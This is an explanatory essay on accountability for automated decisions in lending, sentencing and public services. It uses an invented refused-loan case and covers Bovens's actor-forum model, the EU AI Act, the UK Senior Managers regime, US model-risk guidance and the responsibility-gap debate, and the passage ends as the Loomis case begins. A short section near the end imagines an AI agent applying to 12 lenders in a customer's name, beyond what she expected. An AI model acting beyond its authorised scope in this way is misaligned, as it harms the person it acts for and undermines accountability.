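# Accountability for automated decisions in credit, criminal justice and public services

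## What it means to be accountable for an automated decision

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes or shapes through a score or a recommendation. Lenders use such systems to grant or refuse credit. Judges consult them when deciding whether to release or detain a defendant, and public agencies use them to determine who qualifies for a benefit and who has to pay one back. Some are machine-learning models, whose behaviour comes from patterns in past data; others apply a short formula. Accountability concerns who has to answer for the decision and what happens if the answer is inadequate.

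In a fully automated decision, the system's output takes effect without anyone looking at the case, as when a lender's software refuses an application and sends the letter. Other systems only produce a risk score, a number or grade that predicts how a person will behave, such as whether she will repay a loan or return to court, and an official or employee considers the score when deciding. A rule-based calculation need not predict anything. For example, an agency's program may apply the formula in the regulations to a claimant's declared income and household size. These forms can be combined, since a rule-based calculation can take effect by itself or go to an official first, and a rule can refuse everyone whose risk score is below a certain number.

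The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, reserves its stricter standards for decisions that are *solely* automated and have legal or similarly significant effects. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) uses a wider definition, which covers both systems that make decisions and systems that produce information for a person to use in deciding. The wider definition is better for studying accountability, because if only full automation counted, an organisation could escape scrutiny by involving an employee, however little that employee contributed to the decision.

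### A refused loan

An invented case helps distinguish the parties. Joan Pereira applies to Tolland Bank for a loan. The bank buys her credit score from Fenwick, a credit bureau, which collects records of people's borrowing and sells reports and scores. Fenwick computes the score with a statistical model built by Marsh Analytics, a software firm. Tolland refuses applicants who score below 600. Pereira's score is 580, so Peter Lund, a loan officer at the bank, sends her a refusal. But Fenwick's file on her wrongly records a missed payment, an error that lowered her score by 40 points. Her correct score is 620, above the cut-off.

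The case contains a prediction (the score) and a rule (the cut-off). Whether it is also a fully automated decision depends on whether Lund is free to lend to someone at 580 and whether he ever does. No software malfunctioned. Marsh's model produced the score it was designed to produce from the record it received, and Tolland's rule compared two numbers correctly.

### Actor and forum

Most writing on algorithmic accountability starts from a definition that the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens developed for the institutions of the European Union in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, either of which can be a person or an organisation. The actor must explain and defend what it did to the forum. The forum may then question the actor and judge its account, and that judgement can have consequences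 for the actor.

Scholars have disagreed about whether accountability requires consequences. Some consider reporting, justifying and debating enough. Bovens holds that consequences must be possible, even if none follow, because that possibility distinguishes being held to account from providing information without commitment. He avoids the word "sanction" because it would exclude ombudsmen, who in many countries have no formal power to punish but still secure redress. His consequences include bad publicity, a fine, a resignation and the forum's power to block or amend the decision. That power matters most to Pereira, who presumably cares more about getting the loan than about Tolland being fined.

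Bovens lists at least five kinds of forum: political (voters, parliaments), legal (courts), administrative (auditors, inspectors, ombudsmen), professional (peers and disciplinary bodies) and social (interest groups, clients, the public). They want different information and apply different standards, so an actor may satisfy one and fail another. He is cautious about social forums, which often lack the power to judge and impose consequences. A rejected customer who writes to her bank is in much the same position, unless a law gives her letter legal force.

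Under this definition, the loan involves several accountability relationships at once. Tolland owes Pereira an account of the refusal, because the bank made the decision, set the cut-off and chose to rely on Fenwick's score. It may also owe one to its supervisor or to a court. Fenwick has to answer for the record to Pereira as its subject, to Tolland as its buyer, and to whatever authority oversees credit reporting. Marsh has to answer for the model, including the choice to deduct 40 points for one missed payment. Its most obvious forum is its customer, Fenwick, and Pereira may never learn that Marsh exists. Lund answers to his superiors for how he used his discretion, and has little to account for if he had none.

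*LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, makes explicit the standards against which the forum judges, which Bovens's short definition leaves implicit. In this case it is not obvious whether Tolland should have checked the file of an applicant who fell only 20 points short, or whether a bank may accept a bureau's records without checking them. Until someone settles that, a forum will have no basis for saying that Tolland did wrong, however fully Tolland explains itself.

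### Responsibility, liability and transparency

People also use "accountable" to praise an organisation that behaves openly and fairly. Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, calls this accountability as a virtue and distinguishes it from accountability as a mechanism, the actor-forum relationship. Tolland might have the virtue, with courteous staff and sensible lending policies, even if nobody outside has the power to question it. The mechanism is easier to check for and is what matters for laws and procedures.

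Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), Cooper, Laufer and colleagues follow the philosopher Joel Feinberg in holding that a person is to blame only if they caused a harm and were at fault. Someone can owe an account without meeting either condition. A company officer may owe one because of her rank, or because she is the person able to explain. If a clerk at Fenwick mistyped the payment record, the clerk is to blame, but Tolland still owes Pereira an account of its refusal. Cooper and colleagues argue that being to blame for a harm is almost always enough to make someone an accountable actor, and that suffering the harm is almost always enough to give someone a place in the forum.

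Legal liability is about who pays. Cooper and colleagues distinguish accountable parties, who step forward to answer, from liable parties, who step forward to compensate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that writers often conflate responsibility with liability and so overlook answerability. A party can also meet one obligation without the other. Under strict liability a firm pays without any proof of fault, so Fenwick could compensate Pereira and never explain how the entry got there. Tolland could explain everything, correct the decision and pay nothing.

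Bovens treats transparency as necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because information can be public without any particular forum examining it. With automated decisions, the disclosure may also concern the wrong thing. If Marsh published its whole model, Pereira could verify that a file with that missed payment produces 580, but she would still have no loan. Cobbe and colleagues argue that problems often originate outside the model, in the purposes people use it for or the assumptions they bring to it, and that an account must therefore cover the whole process from commissioning to consequences. They add that too much information, or the wrong kind, can conceal what matters.

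### Four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were eroding accountability and described four barriers to it. In 2022 Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, asked how machine learning had changed each barrier.

**Many hands.** So many people contribute to a computer system that it can be hard to say whose act caused a harm. When companies develop software, no one person is responsible for all the choices. Separate teams write separate modules, the finished system depends on other systems, and the hardware adds its own faults. With machine learning, different people may also frame the prediction task, choose the data, select the model and monitor it after release, and they often build on components that another company trained for general use. In Pereira's case, Lund can point to the cut-off, Tolland to the score, Fenwick to the model or to whoever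 reported the payment, and Marsh to the data. Most of this would be true, so it is hard to remove the barrier by asking people to be honest. Cooper and colleagues nonetheless see tracing such harms as a technical problem that people can solve.

A forum can also respond by choosing whom to hold to account. Bovens describes four options: the organisation itself, its most senior person, any member for the conduct of the whole organisation, or each individual for his or her own contribution. He considers the last the most morally adequate, but it requires knowing who did what. Holding the organisation to account does not require that inquiry, and courts often do this.

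Developers can present bugs as an unavoidable hazard of software, for which nobody is at fault. But what counts as unavoidable changes as testing tools improve, and an error once put down to bad luck can come to count as negligence. Machine learning makes the excuse easier to use, because a statistical model is certain to make some mistakes. Cooper and colleagues imagine a tumour-detection system that is 94 per cent accurate, whose makers can describe each missed tumour as part of the expected 6 per cent. Fenwick could likewise say that any large set of credit files contains some errors. That may be true, but the number of errors depends partly on what Fenwick spends on checking, and the overall rate does not excuse leaving Pereira's record wrong once she has pointed out the error.

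Lund might tell Pereira that "the system" turned her down. Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which played a causal part but intended nothing. A more sophisticated version of this excuse appeals to mathematics. Cooper and colleagues recount that when critics found bias in a risk-assessment tool made by Northpointe, the company responded that different definitions of fairness are incompatible and pointed to a measure that showed no bias. Researchers disagree over whether the system could be the actor at all. Kun, in *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025), looks for ways to make AI itself accountable, and complains that in too many cases people cannot question or sanction it. Cooper and colleagues object even to the phrase "accountable algorithms", because it moves the obligation from people to technology. For a credit score their objection seems right, because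 withdrawing the model would be a consequence for Marsh and Fenwick but not for the model.

**Ownership without liability.** Firms claim strong property rights in their systems but use licences and terms of service to disclaim responsibility for what the systems do. Those property rights can also prevent people from finding out how a system works. Cobbe and colleagues cite an Australian case in which an applicant could not find out how an automated system had calculated rental subsidies, because a third party owned the system and it was protected by intellectual property rights.

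These barriers are drawn from examples, which don't show how often each one defeats a complaint. Much the same list is still in use, for example in *Follow the Norm* (2026), a paper on the reasons that AI models give for their outputs. The barriers can also change. Cooper and colleagues observe that computer scientists could have dismissed discriminatory outputs as just another bug, but came to treat them as something developers should correct.

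### What each mechanism is meant to supply

Lawmakers and organisations have devised several mechanisms to keep someone answerable, and each supplies a different part of the relationship between actor and forum.

| Mechanism | Part of the relationship | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner | An identifiable actor | A Tolland manager who must answer for the use of Fenwick's score |
| Limit on delegation | An actor who keeps authority over the decision | A rule against leaving refusals to software alone |
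| Human review | A person who can depart from the output in a single case | Lund examines the file behind the 580 and may approve the loan |
| Audit trail | Information for the forum | The file, score, cut-off and Lund's actions as they stood that day |
| Statement of reasons | Explanation to the affected person | A letter telling Pereira that a missed payment lowered her score |
| Right to contest, with access to evidence | Questions, judgement and a changed decision | Pereira disproves the entry and Tolland reconsiders her at 620 |
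| Published audit or register | Information and scrutiny of the system as a whole | A test of how often Fenwick's files contain such errors |

Human review and limits on delegation operate before the decision takes effect. In Bovens's terms they are forms of control, because accountability looks back at conduct. They matter to accountability because they determine whether a person will have something to answer for.

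*LAAF* holds that accountability exists only when an actor, a forum, standards, a process and implications are all present, and the table suggests why mechanisms fall short when used alone. A letter of reasons tells Pereira about the missed payment, but if nobody has to hear her reply, she has only gained information. *Accountability Capture* (2025), by Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, argues that almost any record-keeping can support accountability when it helps to provide an account to a forum. By the same reasoning, a log that no outsider can demand supports very little accountability. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) describes contesting a decision as the affected person's own way of demanding an account, and the organisation may comply, negotiate a partial change, deflect or refuse. Tolland's choice will depend a good deal on what it stands to lose by refusing.

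### The EU AI Act's high-risk category

The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires several of these mechanisms, including logging and human oversight, for systems it classifies as high-risk. It also gives affected people a right to explanation. High-risk systems remain legal. One way a system can fall into this category is through Annex III, which lists specified uses in eight areas, including essential private and public services, law enforcement and the administration of justice. The list includes scoring a person's creditworthiness, with an exception for detecting financial fraud, and evaluating eligibility for essential public benefits.

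The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify a system by its intended purpose, so a high-risk system remains high-risk when a human reviewer such as Lund is added. A bureau's scoring system is also high-risk, even when a separate lender uses the scores to decide on a loan. On that reading, Fenwick is the deployer, the Act's term for the organisation that uses a system, but this does not by itself settle what the Act requires of Tolland.

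These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, moved that date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring. It also set a date of 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under EU safety legislation. Its preamble cites delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national oversight. Under the amendment, if Fenwick's scoring system is in service before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties will apply to it only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. For older systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

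## Naming one person as responsible for a system

A named owner is an identified person who must answer for how an organisation builds or uses a system. Suppose Tolland Bank gives that role to Margaret Teale, its head of consumer lending, for the credit score it buys from Fenwick. Teale never sees Joan Pereira's application, but she answers for the decision to rely on the score, for the cut-off of 600 and for any checks the bank makes on Fenwick's records. Peter Lund, the loan officer, is at most a human reviewer, and he answers for how he handled a single file.

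Teale's role is also separate from the bank's liability. Tolland may have to compensate Pereira even if Teale did nothing wrong, and a regulator might penalise Teale for careless oversight even if the bank owes customers nothing. Naming her is one response to the problem of many hands, because the organisation decides beforehand who will have to explain.

### The argument for an owner

The case for naming someone rests on four premises:

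1. The owner knows how the system works and how the organisation uses it, or can find out.
2. She can change the system or stop its use.
3. Someone with authority will ask her about it.
4. She will bear consequences if her answers are inadequate.

If all four are true, she has a reason to look for errors before anyone complains, and a forum has someone who can explain what happened and correct it. They have to be true of the same person. An engineer at Marsh Analytics may understand the model, and a director at Tolland may be able to drop it, but that is little use if the two never speak.

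The first two premises are in tension. Teale can change things because she is senior, but her seniority also keeps her away from the files. She probably doesn't need to follow the mathematics, but she does need to know roughly how often Fenwick's records are wrong, which applicants the score handles badly and what her staff do with it. When an organisation buys a system, the system's owner mostly controls how it is used, not how it is designed. Teale can move the cut-off, order a manual check of anyone just below it, or cancel the contract, but she cannot alter the 40 points that Marsh's model deducts for a missed payment.

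The third premise depends on the forum. A name in an internal register does nothing if no outsider reads it. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised unlawful welfare debts, had identifiable senior officials in charge while it ran. Consequences can make an owner careful, but they can also make her defensive. Teale might spend her time collecting signatures to show that she asked the right questions, and very little of it checking whether the records are accurate. The best place to look for evidence of how often this happens is a scheme that has been naming individuals for a decade.

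### The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had avoided blame by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. It wrote in 2013 that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". The Senior Managers and Certification Regime followed, for banks in 2016 and later for insurers and most other financial firms. It is run by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how firms treat customers, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers.

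The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) describes how the regime makes individuals responsible. Each of a firm's most senior decision-makers needs a regulator's approval and has a statement of responsibilities, which lists what he or she must answer for. The firm also draws up a map showing how these responsibilities fit together. One post, the chief operations function, covers internal operations and technology. Firms must assign prescribed responsibilities, including the firm's approach to outsourcing, to someone on the senior team.

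These documents assign responsibility by area of business, and an automated decision system can fall into several areas at once. Tolland's use of a credit score is partly technology, partly outsourcing and partly lending. If Tolland were a British bank, its chief operations officer might be the accountable senior manager for the software, while someone else answered for the lending policy that set the cut-off. Teale might not be a senior manager under the regime. The bank would still have to decide which of them answers for a wrong refusal.

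Senior managers must take "reasonable steps" to control their part of the business and to oversee anything they delegate. *How senior management in regulated finance can comply with dual regulation*, a guide by the law firm Doyle Clayton, describes a further statutory duty of responsibility, under which the FCA can act against a manager when misconduct occurs in her area. The FCA must prove that she did not take the steps that someone in her position could reasonably be expected to take. Parliament originally passed a rule requiring managers to prove that they had taken such steps, but abandoned it before it came into force.

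A manager can be held personally responsible for a computer system that another company runs. TSB, a retail bank, moved its customers to a new IT platform in 2018, and the migration disrupted its services. The regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. The PRA then fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, for failing, in the words of a Bank of England news release, "to take reasonable steps" to ensure that TSB properly managed and supervised the outsourcing. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) set his penalty at £81,620, reduced from £116,600 because he settled early. The PRA penalised him for his supervision of the supplier, which is the part of the work that an owner in Teale's position can control.

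### How often individuals are punished

Such penalties are rare. According to GRIP's *One senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR*, a freedom of information request found one enforcement action in the regime's first seven years, a £642,430 fine in 2018 for Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, over his response to an anonymous letter. Linklaters' *PRA takes the UK's first enforcement action* calls Abarca's case the first for breach of the conduct rules that apply only to senior managers. In 2024, City AM's *FCA under pressure to close cases into senior management* counted 68 investigations since 2017 and two final notices, in which the regulator announces a penalty.

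Figures that the law firm HSF Kramer (2024) obtained from the FCA show that between 2022 and October 2024 the FCA took action in two senior manager cases and closed 28 without action, or about 93 per cent of the cases with a known outcome. Another 23 were still open. The FCA's chief executive had told a House of Lords committee that only a third of the cases it opens should end without action. The number of new cases also fell, from 12 in 2022 to 11 in 2023 and one in the first ten months of 2024.

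The FCA has since turned more of its attention to individuals. GRIP's *Why the City’s enforcement drop signals stronger supervision, not leniency* reports 127 open enforcement operations in 2025/26, covering 218 individuals and 108 firms. But the recent penalties it describes mostly concern dishonesty, and several follow a court's findings. Stephenson Harwood's *FCA Decision Notice in the case of Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor* analyses another recent case, about a manager's failure to tell the regulator that a foreign authority had frozen his accounts. Of all the individuals discussed here, only Abarca faced action over a computer system, and his case concerned a failed migration, not a model that made decisions about customers.

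The small number of penalties could mean that managers behave well because they fear the regime, or that the regulators cannot prove their cases. The PRA says the regime is mainly a tool for supervisors, who ask a firm which manager will fix a problem and follow up with that person. In an internal survey in 2019, about 70 per cent of PRA supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account. On this view, the regime relies mostly on the third premise, because managers expect questions even if they don't expect fines.

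The 2020 evaluation also surveyed a sample of 140 firms and their senior managers. Of the managers who answered, 94 per cent said the regime had improved behaviour in the industry. The PRA warned against reading too much into a survey of regulated firms by their regulator. In a more independent survey, the Banking Standards Board asked bank employees whether their leaders take responsibility, especially when things go wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58 per cent in 2016 to 66 per cent in 2019. This rise is modest, and without a comparison group there is no way to tell how much of it the regime caused.

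Evidence that firms discipline their own staff is weaker. Firms must notify the PRA when they take disciplinary action for a breach of the conduct rules, and in about four and a half years it received 16 notifications about senior managers, compared with roughly 7,850 approved senior roles. Firms cut the variable pay of responsible individuals after nearly 400 adverse events between 2014 and 2018, but the pay rules are older than the regime, and the PRA could not show that the regime had added to their effect. On the whole, the evaluation provides stronger evidence that named people are questioned than that they are penalised for poor answers.

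The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) aims to halve the regulatory burden and would repeal the detailed statutory provisions on statements of responsibilities, along with the statutory duty to notify breaches. The regulators could set their own requirements in their rulebooks instead, so firms might still have to produce the statements. Some firms and other respondents warned that cutting the number of senior roles too far could leave accountability gaps. The main changes need primary legislation, which the government said in April 2026 it would introduce when parliamentary time allowed.

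### What regulators and Parliament have said about AI

British regulators have consistently said that the existing regime already covers AI. At an October 2025 hearing of the House of Commons Treasury Committee (2025), which scrutinises the financial regulators, the FCA's David Geale said that individuals in firms are answerable for harm that AI causes to consumers. In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), the committee criticised the authorities for a "wait and see" approach and asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of 2026, including a clearer account of who in a firm is answerable for such harm.

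The Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA rejected the criticism in April 2026, replying that existing rules apply and that they would intervene in proportion to the risk (Financial Institutions News, *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism*, 2026). In June the FCA repeated that it would write no new regulations for AI. According to FOW (2026), it promised to publish examples of good and poor practice later in the year.

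The most detailed official thinking is in the Mills Review, a report on AI in retail finance that Sheldon Mills led for the FCA, published in July 2026. It distinguishes five modes by the person's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) reports that no respondent wanted to change the accountability model, and that the review considers it robust for the first three modes. The review is less confident about the last two, where people only approve what the system does or watch it. TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* explains that opaque systems and model drift (a model's loss of accuracy as conditions change) could open a gap between the outcomes of decisions and what a manager can oversee.

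That worry concerns the first two premises and bears directly on "reasonable steps". If a credit-scoring system stays the same from month to month, Teale can commission a test, read the results and act on them. If the system changes, or a series of connected systems makes the decision, last year's test may be a poor guide to today's refusals. The review therefore recommends that firms show their results through continuous monitoring instead of occasional validation. It also asks the FCA to clarify how the regime applies when decisions are spread across systems. CMS's *The Mills Review* likewise expects the framework to be strained as AI moves from assisting people to acting with delegated authority. Managers still don't know how much monitoring would be enough to protect them.

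### Model owners and chief AI officers in the United States

American bank supervisors instead assigned responsibility model by model. Their 2011 guidance on model risk, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 11-7, made "model owners" accountable for a model's use and performance. An owner, usually in the business unit that relied on the model, had to make sure that the bank developed it properly and validated it before use. Staff independent of the owner had to challenge the model, and the guidance said that their challenge depended on competence, incentives and influence. These conditions are close to the first two premises, applied to the people who check the owner's work.

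On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists it among the documents they rescinded, along with a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the new guidance still covers governance, including clear roles and responsibilities, and the validation of products from outside vendors. But the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

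The new definition of a model covers statistical methods like Fenwick's score but excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that have no statistical or economic theory behind them. If Tolland picked 600 because it was a round number, its cut-off might fall outside the definition, even though the cut-off turned Pereira's score into a refusal. A bank could then have a diligent owner for its model without making anyone responsible for the cut-off.

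US federal agencies name someone at a much higher level. A 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, M-25-21, required each agency to keep or appoint a chief AI officer, a post that a 2024 memorandum had introduced. For "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, agencies had to adopt minimum practices such as testing, monitoring and human oversight, or stop using the system. The chief AI officer could waive a practice for a particular system but had to give written reasons, and the agency had to report the waiver. This waiver process is good for accountability because it ties a named official to a specific choice.

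Federal agencies listed more than 1,700 uses of AI in 2024, so an officer who covers a large department can know only a few of them well. The 2025 memorandum also made the same officer responsible for promoting AI within the agency, which is hard to reconcile with the duty to stop its use.

| Role | What the person answers for | Who asks | Consequences for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK senior manager | An area of the business | FCA and PRA | Fine or ban, both rare; loss of pay |
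| US model owner (2011 guidance) | One model's use and performance | Internal validators, bank examiners | Whatever the bank decides |
| US chief AI officer | AI across an agency, and waivers | Agency head, Office of Management and Budget | No specific penalty in the memorandum |

A model owner probably knows the most about the system, but a UK senior manager has the most to lose. To benefit from both the owner's knowledge and the manager's incentive, a bank would have to ensure that the owner reports what they learn to the manager, who can act on it.

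### The responsibility gap

All of these schemes assume that somebody could justly answer for what the system does. The philosopher Andreas Matthias denied this for one class of machines in *The responsibility gap* (2004). His argument can be set out in steps:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among alternatives.
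2. A learning machine acts on rules that it has formed from experience, and nobody wrote those rules.
3. Its makers and operators therefore cannot, even in principle, fully predict what it will do.
4. So they lack the control that responsibility for its behaviour requires.
5. The machine is not a responsible agent either.

It follows that nobody is responsible for some harms. Matthias thought that society would not give up such machines and that the traditional ways of assigning responsibility could not close this gap.

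The third step has less force for a typical credit score than for the machines Matthias had in mind, which keep learning while in use. Marsh trained its model once, and anyone with access to it can put in Pereira's file and get 580 every time. For systems that keep changing, the argument is weakest where it infers a lack of control from unpredictable behaviour. Everyone at Fenwick can predict that some files will be wrong, even though nobody there can say in advance which ones. Selling scores on that basis, with a given amount of checking, is a choice under known risk, and people are responsible for such choices all the time. A defender of Matthias can reply that this works only for kinds of error that people foresaw. If a model fails in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed, it seems unfair to blame Teale.

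Daniel Tigard denies that there is any gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), he argues that responsibility takes several forms, including being open to demands for reasons, and that our practices are flexible enough to deal with machines. Peter Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), grants that gaps may occur but says that those who warn of them have to explain when they occur and why they matter. Accidents without a culprit are nothing new, and the victim can still receive compensation. This seems right about money but is less satisfying for Pereira, who also wants someone to find out what happened and correct it.

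*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, helps to separate these complaints. A culpability gap exists when it would not be fair to blame or punish anyone. A moral accountability gap exists when the people involved can no longer understand and explain their own conduct to others, and a public accountability gap exists when officials cannot explain their conduct to a public forum. An active responsibility gap exists when people don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or aren't able or motivated to fulfil it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that organisations and laws, as well as technology, cause these gaps, so they can arise even with systems that don't use machine learning.

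Matthias's argument is mostly about culpability. Naming an owner is better suited to closing the other gaps. Teale can have a duty to monitor the score and explain the bank's use of it even when a failure is nobody's fault. Cooper and colleagues likewise hold that someone can be required to give an account without being to blame.

In an earlier paper on autonomous systems, published in 2018, Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for what they called meaningful human control. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. The tracing condition requires an outcome to be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands what it can do and recognises her own responsibility for it. Neither condition requires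 anyone to control the system moment by moment.

The refusal to lend to Pereira fails the tracking condition. Tolland has good reason to avoid lending to people who won't repay, but the system responded to a missed payment that never occurred. Appointing Teale doesn't fix this unless she has the records checked. Putting her name on a form also isn't enough to meet the tracing condition. If she doesn't understand the score's limits, a forum can trace the decision to her, but nobody meets the condition.

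### An owner who cannot stop the system

Suppose Teale has only the title. The contract bars her from seeing the model. The bank's credit committee sets the cut-off, and only the board can end the arrangement with Fenwick, which it has twice declined to do. She notices that many refused applicants later prove that their records were wrong, and she reports it, but the refusals continue.

She still has some responsibility. She can tell a forum what she saw, whom she told and what they said, and if she had kept quiet, she would be to blame for that. But the committee and the board are responsible for the continued refusals. If she also had no access to the complaints, she could tell a forum nothing useful, and her title would only give the bank someone to blame.

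In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the title phrase for people who take the blame for a system over which they had limited control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In Elish's version, a person absorbs the blame and protects the technology. Her cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators relied on misleading instruments, and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, whose pilots suddenly had to take over when the autopilot disconnected.

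Elish was writing about operators, and Lund fits her description more closely than Teale does. The "reasonable steps" test gives an owner like Teale some protection, because a regulator would have to consider what she could actually have done. But if the test clears her, someone else has to answer for the system. The board members would be the obvious candidates, provided that the forum asks who had the power to stop the system and not just whose name is on it.

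### Experiments on responsibility and checking

Another argument for naming an owner is that people who expect to answer for a result will check more carefully. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). Students carried out a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes missed a problem or gave wrong advice. Those held accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors from relying on the aid.

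Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave 25 commercial pilots a similar test in *Automation Bias* (1998), and telling the pilots they were accountable made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments, and they made fewer errors. This is a correlation in a small group, and conscientious pilots may both feel responsible and check more. Still, the study suggests that a statement of responsibilities might not change an experienced manager's habits much. Both studies tested the people at the controls, so they are better evidence about Lund than about Teale, who is further from the decisions.

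The design of a system can also weaken the feeling of responsibility. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. In each, participants had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving some participants with all six actions and others with four, two or one. In the last round every action led to a crash, and participants then rated on a seven-point scale how responsible they and others were.

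In this experiment, people with only one option felt less responsible than those in each of the other groups and saw a weaker link between their own action and the crash. They also made more accurate choices. Among the groups with two, four or six options, neither the ratings nor the accuracy differed significantly. So a system could remove many bad options without making people feel less responsible, as long as it left them a real choice. However, accuracy improved only when the choice was removed altogether.

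It is less clear whether the participants shifted blame to the machine. According to the paper's abstract, their judgements of the AI's responsibility did not change, but the results section reports a significant difference between the group with one option and the group with six. Ratings of the developer's responsibility stayed the same. The participants were not experts, nothing real was at stake, and their ratings measure how they felt after a crash, not how carefully they checked. Still, if Tolland's software let Lund click only "refuse" for anyone at 580, he would probably feel little responsibility for the refusal.

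Outsiders judge these decisions differently again. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults to assess a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. The doctor had either accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation of standard or unusual care. Participants judged the doctor more reasonable for accepting a recommendation of standard care, but rejecting a recommendation of unusual care gave no comparable protection. If the same holds in lending, Lund is safest when he agrees with a recommendation to take the usual course, so he has little incentive to look for Fenwick's mistakes.

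### Agents that act through someone's account

An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, often using ordinary software and websites. Suppose Tolland gives Lund an agent that opens applications, fetches reports from Fenwick and sends out letters, all under his login. One afternoon, while he is in a meeting, the agent misreads a field and refuses 200 people, and the bank's records show all 200 refusals as his.

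He knew nothing about the refusals and could not have stopped them, but he is the first person anyone will ask about them, and he may suffer for them. That makes him a moral crumple zone almost by default. It would be better to name the manager who decided that the agent could use his account and send refusals without approval. Giving the agent a separate identity linked to that manager would at least direct questions to the right person.

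The same problem arises on the customer's side. Pereira might ask her own AI agent to find her a loan, and it might apply to 12 lenders in her name with the wrong income. She bears some responsibility because she chose the goal and gave the agent access. But she probably didn't know it would apply to so many lenders, and the company that built it may have disclaimed responsibility in its terms of service.

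Official guidance covers this only in part. Lewis Silkin's *FCA publishes outcome of Mills Review on AI driven change* (2026) says that agents acting for firms or consumers need careful analysis, and lists accountability and outsourcing among the open issues. Freeths' *FCA's Mills Review* adds that accountability is becoming harder to divide among firms, senior managers, technology suppliers and model developers, and that the FCA is considering whether some AI services consumers use resemble regulated advice. In the United States, the OCC and other regulators excluded agentic AI from their April 2026 guidance, calling it novel and rapidly evolving, and said they would ask for public comment on banks' use of it.

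Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority went further in January 2026 with a governance framework for agentic AI, which advises organisations to limit in advance what an agent can access and to specify when a human must approve an action. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology followed in February with a concept paper on how to identify agents and link their actions to the person who authorised them. Both are voluntary. They suggest a fairly simple arrangement for Tolland. The agent could prepare Lund's refusals but would need his approval to send them, and a named manager would decide what else the agent may do and be able to shut it off.

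## When a risk score counts as the decision

If Peter Lund approves a refusal that software has prepared for him, Tolland Bank's records will name him as the person who decided, but he may not be the decision-maker in law. EU law restricts significant decisions that are fully automated, and American defendants have a right to an individual sentence, so it can matter whether the person who signed made up his own mind. Courts have approached this question in two different ways. In 2016 Wisconsin's highest court examined a judge's reasons for one defendant's sentence and concluded that a risk score had not determined it. In 2023 the EU's highest court considered how lenders generally used a credit score and concluded that the credit bureau made a decision by calculating it.

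### Loomis: a risk score at sentencing

In the Supreme Court of Wisconsin case *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two less serious charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other three charges under an agreement that let the judge take them into account.

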